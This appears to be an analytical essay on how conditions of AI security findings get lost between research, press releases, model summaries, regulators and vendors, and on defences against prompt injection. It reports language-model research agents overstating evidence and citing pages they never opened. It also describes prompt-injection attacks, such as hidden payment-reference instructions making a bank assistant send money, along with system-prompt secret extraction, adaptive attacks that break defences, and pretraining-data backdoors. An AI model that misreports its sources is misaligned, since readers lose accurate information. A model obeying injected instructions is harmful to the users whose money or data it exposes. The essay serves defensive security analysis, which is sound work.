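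Some compliance checks would not reveal the difference. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a yes-or-no item on whether robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". Both companies could truthfully answer yes to a similar question about their security tests, whatever the results.

Under the Act, providers can record the missing conditions in a system's instructions for use. Article 13 of the 2021 proposal said these instructions had to state the level of cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested" and any foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. Nolte and colleagues cite the same provision in the final Act. The proposal doesn't expressly require a description of the attacker, but a hospital would need one to judge whether the tests covered the people who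 can access its scans.

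## Why the conditions get lost

A company can pass on the conditions of a test only if the researchers reported them, and security papers often leave some out. More conditions disappear when press offices announce a finding, when people or language models summarise it, and when interested parties choose what to show a regulator. Researchers have measured how often AI security papers omit conditions, but most measurements of the later stages come from medicine, psychology or AI policy in general.

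### What the papers leave out

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems such as detecting malware, all from the four leading security conferences. The reviewers looked for ten methodological pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. In 90% of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. The original researchers had acknowledged only 22% of the pitfalls in their papers.

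One of the ten pitfalls is an "inappropriate threat model", which more than half of the papers had at least in part. The term means that researchers built a defence with machine learning but ignored attacks on the machine learning itself, for example by never testing a malware detector against malware designed to fool it. Despite the name, the figure doesn't mean that half of all papers about attacks on AI assume an unrealistic attacker.

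An experiment by Arp and colleagues shows how much an unstated condition can matter. They trained a detector on harmless apps from Google's app store and malicious apps from Chinese stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malicious ones. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, it caught 84.6%, although its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The detector had partly learned to tell apps apart by where they came from, as one of its five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address of Google's store.

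*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar review of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that relied on large language models. About half the papers studied the security or safety of the models themselves, so this review is the most direct measurement for AI security. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls. In 53 papers (73.6%), a reader could not tell exactly which model the researchers had used, and none of the 53 discussed the problem. In 34 papers (47.2%), the researchers seemed to extend at least some of their results to other models without enough evidence.

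Attack success rates can differ considerably between versions of the same model. Evertz and colleagues hid a secret key in each model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1% on another. On two packaged copies of CodeLlama 7B, both compressed to 4 bits per weight, they succeeded 15.5% and 58.2% of the time. If a paper names only "CodeLlama 7B", even a careful journalist can't report which rate applies.

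Researchers also drop conditions when they cite each other. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, traces citations of a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who automatically altered reading-comprehension tests in ways that fooled models but not people. The best model they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one altered test, and a 2019 model scored 69 on the same test. Yet a 2020 paper still cited the experiment as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

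Bowman describes a similar problem with test sets that consist entirely of questions a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by design, and similar models will also do badly, so the scores don't show how often any of them fails on ordinary questions. Several papers cited such results without mentioning how the questions were selected. These case studies show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

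### Press releases

The best evidence on publicity comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. In the relevant cases, 40% of releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper drew from a correlation, and 36% drew conclusions about humans from animal or cell research that went beyond the paper's own.

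Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

| Kind of exaggeration | 2011: release exaggerated | 2011: release did not | 2014–15: release exaggerated | 2014–15: release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claims | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
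| Conclusions about humans | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The result for advice did not hold up, perhaps because of how the researchers defined exaggeration. Bratton and colleagues point out that a press officer who adds a sensible warning against eating too much chocolate would count as exaggerating if the paper contained no such warning.

News stories were 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate causal claims when the press release did (81% against 18%). The 2014 paper summarises this difference as an odds ratio of 20, which a journalist could easily misreport as "20 times as likely". Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and here they rose from about 0.22 (0.18/0.82) to about 4.3 (0.81/0.19), roughly a twentyfold increase.

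Both studies are observational, and neither concerns AI. A dramatic paper might lead press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently, and only an experiment can rule this out (researchers have since run a trial of press-release wording). Scientists also share the blame for exaggerated releases, because they usually help to draft and approve them.

It isn't clear whether exaggerated press releases get more news coverage. In the 2014 study, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims got coverage, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bratton and colleagues found almost no difference, but they describe a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

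Nobody appears to have done a comparable count for AI security. Anthropic's headline about poisoning "LLMs of any size" and Cisco's statement that DeepSeek's R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" fit the pattern, because the institutions' own announcements were less precise than the research. But a few conspicuous cases can't show how often this happens.

### Generics and automatic summaries

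Summaries often contain generics, which are statements about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". For example, researchers may write "models leak data" to mean that some models have output some of their training data, but a compliance officer could take it to mean that every model does so.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested how different audiences read such statements. They asked 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The ratings covered how credible the conclusion was and how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople rated generics as broader and more credible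 than most scientists did, and the two models rated them higher still.

A scientist may therefore write a generic claim without realising how broadly others will read it. Auditors and lawyers may misread claims about AI security in the same way, but this is an inference. They are trained to read documents closely, but few know the research well enough to recognise when a generic claim is true only of some cases.

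Language models also produce generics when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals. It checked whether a summary turned a limited statement into a generic, a past result into a present-tense claim, or a description into a recommendation. One paper reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

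DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies generally increased overgeneralisation. ChatGPT-4o's rate rose from 45% to 60%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%.

Utrecht University wrote in its press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The 73% is the gap between two shares. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 93 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries of them. The study measured whether the wording became broader but did not check whether the broader claims were false, so the press release overgeneralised the study's findings.

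Peters and Chin-Yee made a similar mistake. Their abstract states that model summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad generalisations, but this is based on an odds ratio of 4.85. They also put the increase for LLaMA 3.3 at 39 times. Since 20% of the original abstracts contained a broad conclusion, a 39-fold increase would bring the share to 780%. The share rose by a factor of at most 4.65, from 20% to 93%. The human summaries came from experts writing for doctors, so the comparison doesn't show that models are worse than journalists.

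A model may also have only a paper's abstract to work from. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test covered one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

### Tests of 2026 models

The models in the 2025 study are now old, but newer ones also overstate evidence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that search for sources and write reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one automated agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5. The table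 gives the range across four sets of research questions.

| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more (materially too strong) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These figures can't be compared directly with the 26–73% from 2025, because that study compared the wording of a summary with a single source, while this one compared each conclusion with everything the report cited. They are still a reason to distrust old advice about which model to use. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude because its summaries stayed closest to the originals, but in the 2026 test both Claude models overstated their evidence more often than either OpenAI model.

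Conditions can get lost because AI systems, like human readers, sometimes cite papers they haven't read. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Singha Roy and colleagues found that reading the full documents can reduce overstatement. A system that never opens a paper will miss any condition stated only in the methods section. The study covered research questions in general, so the rates may differ for AI security. The clearest security example is a single case, the AI-generated threat analysis that described the 250-document study without mentioning the gibberish.

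### What regulators see

Even an accurate summary reaches a regulator only if somebody submits it or the regulator finds it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. "Honest broker" is a science policy term for an expert who widens the range of options instead of promoting one.

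For comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites, and cited 83% fewer research articles. This counts against the theory that companies gain influence by flooding regulators with technical evidence, at least in public comments. Companies can also influence policy through lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, which the study didn't cover.

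Preprints (papers posted before peer review) made up 41.9% of all citations to research articles. Commenters of every type cited their own organisations' work, but 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations.

The study provides limited evidence about distortion. Tran and colleagues didn't examine what commenters wrote about their sources, so a comment that quoted a finding with all its conditions counted the same as one that reversed it. They also didn't know whether the citations affected any regulator's decision, or what was on the cited websites, which could include detailed technical reports as well as news stories. The comments were about AI policy in general, not just security.

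The paper also drops a condition between its results and its discussion. According to the discussion, "Business commenters most often refer to their own research". But in the results, 40.3% of the research works that universities cited were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses ranked first only in the share of their self-citations that were to preprints, at 64.1%.

### Who gains from a missing condition

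Broad claims can help researchers' careers. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues that claims about the social benefits of machine learning bring researchers money and influence, while nobody holds them to account if the benefits never appear. Later researchers can then cite the claims as if they were established. The argument is about promised benefits, but it plausibly applies to attacks too, because breaking "large language models" sounds more important than breaking a 4-bit copy of CodeLlama.

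Bowman suggests that researchers who worry about harmful systems may also emphasise the systems' failures in order to discourage companies from using them. This can backfire, because a company that sees its system working well has little reason to believe the same researchers' other warnings.

Security vendors can sell more products if customers believe an attack is common and works on everything. This may be partly why Option One Tech, a supplier to investment firms, described poisoning as "significantly more common" than previously assumed. But Malwarebytes, which also sells security products, pointed out that the poisoned models were small compared with commercial chatbots.

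Developers usually have the opposite interest, which is to make flaws in their own models look minor. Google's statement to the US Copyright Office that a model contains "no copy of the training data" supported its legal position. Anthropic's headline about poisoning doesn't fit this explanation, because it exaggerated a weakness that Anthropic's own models might share.

Journalists work under time pressure, which Sumner and colleagues partly blame for exaggerated health news. Lawyers are expected to choose the evidence that helps their clients, which helps explain why both sides in the dispute over AI-generated images quoted the same paper selectively. An auditor who tracks down a finding's original conditions probably spends time the client didn't ask to pay for.

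These explanations are all plausible, but for AI security they remain inferences from what each party stands to gain. A direct test would compare how vendors, developers and disinterested writers restate the same findings, and nobody appears to have run one.

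## How a misdescribed threat leads to the wrong control

A security manager who reads that a new attack resembles a familiar one will probably choose the familiar defence. This is a particular risk with prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions in untrusted text. The attack is named after SQL injection, which programmers know how to prevent.

### SQL injection and its fix

SQL is the language many websites use to send commands to their databases. Suppose a site looks up customers by taking whatever name a visitor types and pasting it into a command that fetches the matching record. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by a command of their own. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest, which might delete the list of customers.

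The standard fix is a parameterised query. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name, so if an attacker enters a command, the database only searches for a customer with that text as their name. The fix works without anyone having to recognise malicious text.

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Someone had asked a model to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, and the model followed that instruction. Willison called SQL injection "the obvious parallel" and hoped for a similar fix that would separate instructions from data. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he was much more pessimistic. By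 April 2023 he had added a note to the first post in which he called such a fix "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

### Why a language model has no such boundary

An application typically joins its developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents into one text, and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can label the documents as data, or train the model to give the developer's instructions priority. These measures reduce the chance that the model will follow an instruction in a document, but don't eliminate it.

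*Exercise caution when building off LLMs* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, August 2023) gives the example of a bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions and carries out their instructions. An attacker sends a customer a transaction with an instruction hidden in the reference field. When the customer asks whether they are spending more this month, the assistant reads the hidden instruction and sends the customer's money to the attacker.

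In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the NCSC, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two kinds of injection "is dangerous". He argues that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks a language model will always be open to confusion. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may have to do the job without a language model.

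Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported most of this accurately. But it introduced the agency's view with the words "While prompt injection is conceptually similar", the assumption David C had called a misunderstanding. It also described blocking known phrases as "completely ineffective", whereas he had told readers to be wary of it. A phrase filter can still stop a careless attacker, so a company that has one needn't remove it.

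### Filtering text or limiting actions

The two descriptions suggest different controls. A company that sees prompt injection as a familiar kind of bad input may buy a product that detects and blocks it. David C advises readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. If the model is a confusable deputy, the company should assume that some injected instructions will get through and use ordinary software to limit what the model can do. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion in which Willison took part: when a model reads someone's text, its privileges should fall to that person's level. A bank wouldn't let a stranger make payments from a customer's account, so an assistant that has read a stranger's payment reference shouldn't be able to make them either.

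The SQL comparison may lead some people to phrase filters, but a programmer who knows SQL injection well knows that filtering is a poor defence against it and would look for something like a parameterised query. That programmer is more likely to assume, mistakenly, that a complete fix exists, as one does for SQL injection. Willison (2025) notes that parameterised queries, correctly applied, give full protection, and that nobody would trust a database if the protection were only 99% effective.

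Research on both kinds of control supports the NCSC's advice. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Nasr's team adapted its attacks to each defence, whereas many researchers had used fixed lists of known attacks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero.

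Those rates also depend on the test conditions. The team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because it wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be. A headline that says defences fail 90% of the time would therefore mislead a company about its everyday attackers. But the result does mean that a defence with a near-zero failure rate against a fixed list of attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying.

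*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the model itself will remain vulnerable. Its principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

In the strictest design, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a customer a link to their last order, and never sees the results. In a looser design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

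Another design uses two models. One can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads the text but has no tools. The second model might find an email address in a document and store it under a label. The first can then issue a command to email the labelled address without seeing what the label contains. This is quite close to a parameterised query, except that the boundary is in the software around the models. The SQL comparison can still help someone designing a whole system, even though it misleads people about the model.

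All six designs make an agent less flexible. Users could instead approve each sensitive action, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones.

Later but narrower evidence supports the same conclusion. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held used fixed rules, in separate code, to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

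That successful defence was a filter, so it would be wrong to conclude that filters don't work. The programmers knew the secret and could write rules to look for it, but nobody can list every way to word a malicious instruction. The experiment didn't test whether similar rules would stop an agent from making a harmful payment. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose tools the abstract recommends.

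These controls are worth the trouble only if people use the attack. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security team considers indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. According to the paper, Microsoft recommends isolating untrusted text and using fixed rules to stop data from leaving.

### The general argument

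Prompt injection is one example of a broader argument about why inaccurate restatements matter:

1. Organisations choose controls according to how someone has described the threat.
2. Errors in the description carry over into the choice.
3. Budgets are limited, so money spent on the wrong control isn't available for the right one.
4. A passed audit creates confidence, so nobody looks for the gap.

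Each of the four conditions holds some of the time. If all four hold, a distorted finding can leave an organisation less safe than an accurate finding would, and less likely to notice.

A misdescribed threat can lead to the wrong control only if organisations respond to described threats at all. Apruzzese and colleagues collected surveys from 2020 to 2022 in which practitioners mostly treated attacks on machine learning as a low priority. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, for instance, asked why he should prioritise adversarial examples when more common attacks were already getting past detection. A company that takes this view won't choose any AI control, so a misdescribed threat can't lead it to the wrong one. These surveys predate most companies' use of chatbots, and written guidance may matter more now that auditors have AI checklists to work from.

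The second premise fails when the same control works however people describe the threat. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, another NCSC post from August 2023, Martin R lists incidents that ordinary security practice could have prevented. In one, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and many users installed it by mistake. A rule that staff install software only from trusted sources would protect even a manager who mistook this for data poisoning.

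A bad description can even come with good advice. ThreatDown's *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*, a security vendor's account of the 2023 posts, says prompt injection is "not very different from other injection attacks". The NCSC hadn't said this. David C had mentioned SQL injection as a problem engineers know how to solve, and suggested that language models might need different tests. But ThreatDown also repeated Martin R's sound recommendation to put a rules-based system on top of the model to block damaging actions.

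The reverse happened in SecurityInfoWatch's *Add 'Prompt' to the Long List of Injection Attacks*. The chief executive of a company that sells security training wrote there that prompt injection "draws parallels" in substance with code injection, then recommended "stronger filters and rules" and training employees to recognise scams. He didn't suggest limiting what the AI could do. The comparison may not explain his advice, though, since someone who sells training might recommend it against almost any threat.

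Descriptions matter most when two threats look alike but need different controls. In one case from China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a government office's facial recognition and fraudulently obtained $77 million. A company that sees this as a weakness in the recognition model might pay for a better model. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris recommend registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, so that a convincing fake face is no longer enough.

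### When an accurate finding also misleads

Raff and colleagues argue that even an accurate account of an attack can lead a company to spend money badly. They say most applications don't need robust models, which are trained to resist deliberately altered inputs. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

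They compare the two kinds of model with a simple calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. If every error costs the same, and training costs nothing extra, the models break even when

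z = A × p.

Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate on normal inputs and 1% of inputs are attacks, all of which succeed. Out of 10,000 inputs, it gets 495 of the 9,900 normal ones and all 100 attacks wrong, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model that is 94.05% accurate on all 10,000 inputs makes the same number of errors. If robust training lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points, the company is better off with the ordinary model.

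If an attack costs ten times as much as an honest mistake, the same formula with unequal costs gives a break-even accuracy of about 86.3%, so the company could accept a much less accurate robust model. Raff and colleagues note that attacks can cost more, since a borrower whose loan was approved by mistake may repay it, whereas a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. They say robustness should be a primary concern for banks, governments and companies that supply models to others.

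They rate how likely each attack is partly by judgement. For example, they call poisoning "unrealistic" for a typical company, but the 250-document study makes that rating harder to accept for developers who train on text from the public web. Their main point doesn't depend on that rating. A company needs to know both p and the cost of an attack, and laboratory findings usually don't include either.

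Apruzzese and colleagues based their view that real attackers prefer simple methods partly on web pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 screenshots before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. These used tricks such as blurring a company's logo (23 pages), cropping it (20) or leaving out the company's name (16). An attacker can do all of this without calculating how a model will respond.

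The sample contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify confidently, so a more sophisticated page that it confidently classified as legitimate would never have reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also say they can't be certain how the attackers made any given page. Still, a company that spent its whole budget on defending against calculated changes to individual pixels would probably have missed many of these pages.

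Their account of Facebook's defences gives another reason to look beyond the model. To post spam, an attacker must first avoid looking automated, then get an account and behave enough like a normal user. The content classifier that researchers usually study becomes the main obstacle only after that, so even a correct finding about it concerns only the last of four layers.

Both papers weaken the claim that accurate restatements lead to good controls, but they don't show that distortion is harmless. To judge whether a simpler attack would achieve the same thing, a manager still needs to know what access the original attack requires.

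### Money and confidence

An objection to the third premise is that exaggeration can increase the security budget. Suppose a bank's directors give the security team an extra £200,000 because of a frightening but inaccurate story. If the team wastes £150,000 on the threat in the story and spends the rest on access controls, the bank is still safer. Alarm may do some good where managers had been ignoring AI security. But it is an unreliable way to raise money, because directors who approve money for a particular threat will usually expect the team to spend it on that threat.

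As for the fourth premise, a good audit can uncover a mistake instead of hiding it, particularly if the auditor tests the system and doesn't just read its documents. But the test may share the original error. If a company believes that prompt injection consists of certain phrases, its auditor may test the filter with those phrases and find that it works perfectly. The work of Nasr and colleagues is the closest thing to evidence of this, since most of the defences they broke had passed their creators' own tests. But those defences were research prototypes, not controls that an auditor had approved.

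There is very little direct evidence that a distorted account has caused a control to fail. David C bases his claim that security professionals misunderstand prompt injection on his own conversations with them. SecurityInfoWatch put an analogy and a recommendation in the same article, but this doesn't show that any reader bought a filter because of it. None of these sources identifies a company that chose a control because of a distorted account and then suffered an attack that an accurate account would have helped it prevent. Companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a control, so such cases would be hard to find even if they were common. The argument is plausible, and its technical part is strong for prompt injection, but how often the whole sequence happens is unknown.

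### A bank with a hosted model

A hypothetical example shows how the sequence could work. A bank rents a language model from a developer and builds a customer assistant on it. The assistant reads customers' transactions, searches the bank's help pages and can make payments. The developer has fine-tuned the model on the bank's old customer chats. The bank's security team receives distorted versions of four findings.

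| Finding | What the bank hears | Control chosen | Control needed | Who could operate it | What an audit would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in a payment reference made an assistant send money | "Prompt injection is the new SQL injection" | A product that blocks known attack phrases | Software that prevents the assistant from paying anyone after it reads outsiders' text | The bank | Outsiders can't make the assistant send money |
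| Users got a model to write scam emails | "Jailbreaks expose customers' accounts" | A filter for harmful answers | Database rules that show the assistant only the logged-in customer's records | The bank | Customers can't see each other's accounts |
| Researchers with a fine-tuned model's weights recovered its training records | "Hackers can extract AI models" | A query limit to prevent model theft | Removal of personal details from chats before fine-tuning | The bank, before it sends the chats | Customers' details can't leak from the model |
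| Documents planted in pretraining data gave test models a backdoor | "A few hundred files can poison any AI" | A scanner for the bank's help pages | Checks on the pretraining data and tests for backdoors | The model's developer | The model has no backdoor |

In the first row, the filter might block 99% of the attack wordings in the auditor's test. A criminal with an account at the bank could try different wordings on their own assistant until one worked, then send it to 10,000 customers with a one-penny payment each, at a total cost of £100.

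The control in the fourth column means customers can no longer ask the assistant to read a bill and pay it. It is also incomplete, because the hidden text could still make the assistant give a customer false advice, such as to phone a number that belongs to the criminal. The bank would need to check the assistant's answers as well.

The second row is an example of confusing what a model says with what it can do. RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability* calls this a common mistake and distinguishes moderation, which keeps a model from saying bad things, from security, which keeps an attack from making the model leak private data or misuse its tools. A filter for scam emails would let an account balance through because a balance contains nothing offensive.

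The bank can't operate the control in the last row, because it has no access to the pretraining data. But it can ask the developer for evidence and limit the damage a backdoor could do. The payment restriction from the first row would also help, because it would stop the assistant from making a payment in response to a trigger. The best argument for generic controls is that the bank would gain some protection from poisoning even if it had misunderstood the research.

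Real audit guidance may not expose the mistake in the first row. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) include the control "Establish security boundaries for agents". Its five audit steps cover the company's policy on agents, staff training, approvals, monitoring and vendors' documentation, but none has the auditor check whether an outsider's text can trigger a payment.

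Other entries in the guidelines address the threat more directly. One has auditors check whether access rules give people and systems only the privileges they need. Another calls for regular simulated attacks that cover "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more power to act than its job requires. These guidelines are for organisations that use AI services. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's definitions, a bank that builds its own assistant is also an "application provider", responsible for controls in the product it develops. An auditor who worked through all the relevant entries could well find that the assistant can pay strangers, but one who looked only under "agents" could pass the bank based on its training records.

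## Practices that keep a finding accurate

The bank can consider a finding's conditions when choosing a control only if those conditions reach it. Researchers, standards bodies and auditors can pass them on in several ways, from adding one sentence to a press release to conducting an audit that lasts for years.

### Saying what a result does not show

The easiest practice is for researchers to state, next to a result, what they did not test. They know an experiment's limits better than any later reader, and a sentence written at the time may make a long correction unnecessary. Carlini published his essay on copyright only after lawyers had cited the papers it discusses. The sentence's position also matters, since Anthropic put its doubts about larger models below a headline about "LLMs of any size".

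Press officers may worry that a cautious announcement will get less coverage. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. The researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence for some releases, such as "may increase" for a correlation, a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect for others, and both for a third group. For a control group, they suggested only a trivial synonym change. The press offices could accept, edit or reject the suggestions. The team then examined 2,257 news stories.

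| Outcome | With the suggestion vs without (randomised) | Release had the wording vs did not (not randomised) |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines that matched the evidence | 56% vs 52% | 60% vs 32% |
| Main claims in stories that matched the evidence | 62% vs 60% | 67% vs 39% |
| Stories with a statement about cause and effect | 15% vs 10% | 20% vs under 1% |
| Coverage of releases: matching claims | 55% vs 55% | 58–60% in both groups |
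| Coverage of releases: statement about cause and effect | 53% vs 56% | 66% vs 52% |

In the randomised comparison, only the difference in headlines was statistically significant, and it was small. One reason is that many press offices were already careful. By the time of release, 82% of main claims matched the evidence without a suggestion, compared with 91% with one. The suggestions had more effect on statements about cause and effect, which appeared in 40% of releases with a suggestion and 17% without one. If about a fifth of stories repeat such a statement, those 23 extra percentage points should add about five points to the share of stories that include one. The trial found that difference, so the two columns agree better than they first appear to.

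Caution did not detectably reduce coverage in the trial, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. Its margin of error allows a fall from 55% to about 46%. Releases with a statement about cause and effect got more coverage (66% against 52%), but they may have differed in other ways, so this is not evidence that caution attracts journalists.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) reported in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that exaggerated causal claims became less common after researchers began studying them. This suggests that press offices can change their habits, but it doesn't prove that the research caused the change.

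These results are encouraging for AI security, though they may not fully transfer. Adams and colleagues infer that journalists respond to how confident a claim sounds, whatever the study's design. They expect cautious wording to work for other kinds of evidence too, but say this remains to be confirmed. Writing "may" in a vulnerability announcement makes readers less sure of the claim, but it doesn't tell them other things they need to know, such as that the attacker needed a copy of the weights. The press offices in the trial also belonged to universities, journals and funders, whereas many AI security announcements come from companies that sell the model or the defence.

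When a press release included a statement about cause and effect, 80% of news stories left it out. A condition that would change a reader's decision therefore belongs in the headline or the main claim, as in "every model we tested".

### Shared names for attacks

A shared vocabulary helps readers recognise when two documents describe the same attack. The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques used against AI systems, with defences and case studies. In May 2026, the catalogue listed 101 techniques under 16 broader tactics (MITRE, 2026).

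A citation to a technique in a catalogue needs a version number because technique names change. MITRE now updates its ATLAS catalogue every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). In September 2025, it renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). An auditor with an older checklist might look for the old name and wrongly conclude that MITRE had dropped the technique.

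Naming an attack can stop people from confusing it with others, but the name doesn't include the conditions of a finding. The 250-document study and the mass mailings to Gmail's spam filter both involved poisoned training data, although the attackers, systems and effects were very different. An attack's name also doesn't specify what the attacker knew, so the draft European standard's separate clause on attacker knowledge is useful.

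ATLAS records whether anyone has used a technique outside a laboratory, a condition that restatements often lose. MITRE calls a technique "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. But each label describes a whole technique, so one poisoned spam filter could justify "realized" for data poisoning in general, and a reader might then think that criminals had put a backdoor in a large language model.

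Both vocabularies are free, but they take time to learn and keep up with. No study appears to have tested whether people who use them misreport fewer findings.

### Standard flaw reports

A flaw report can record the conditions in which a flaw was found, which the model's name alone leaves out. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws to developers, security agencies or public databases, and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, but to identify the model, most asked only for its name or left further details to an open text box. Developers said that to fix a flaw they also need to know the version, how the reporter reached the model (for example, through a website or another company's product) and the location, because laws differ.

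Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence. The answers determine which questions come next. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several organisations at once. The question about harm is particularly useful because it separates harm that has happened from harm that could happen.

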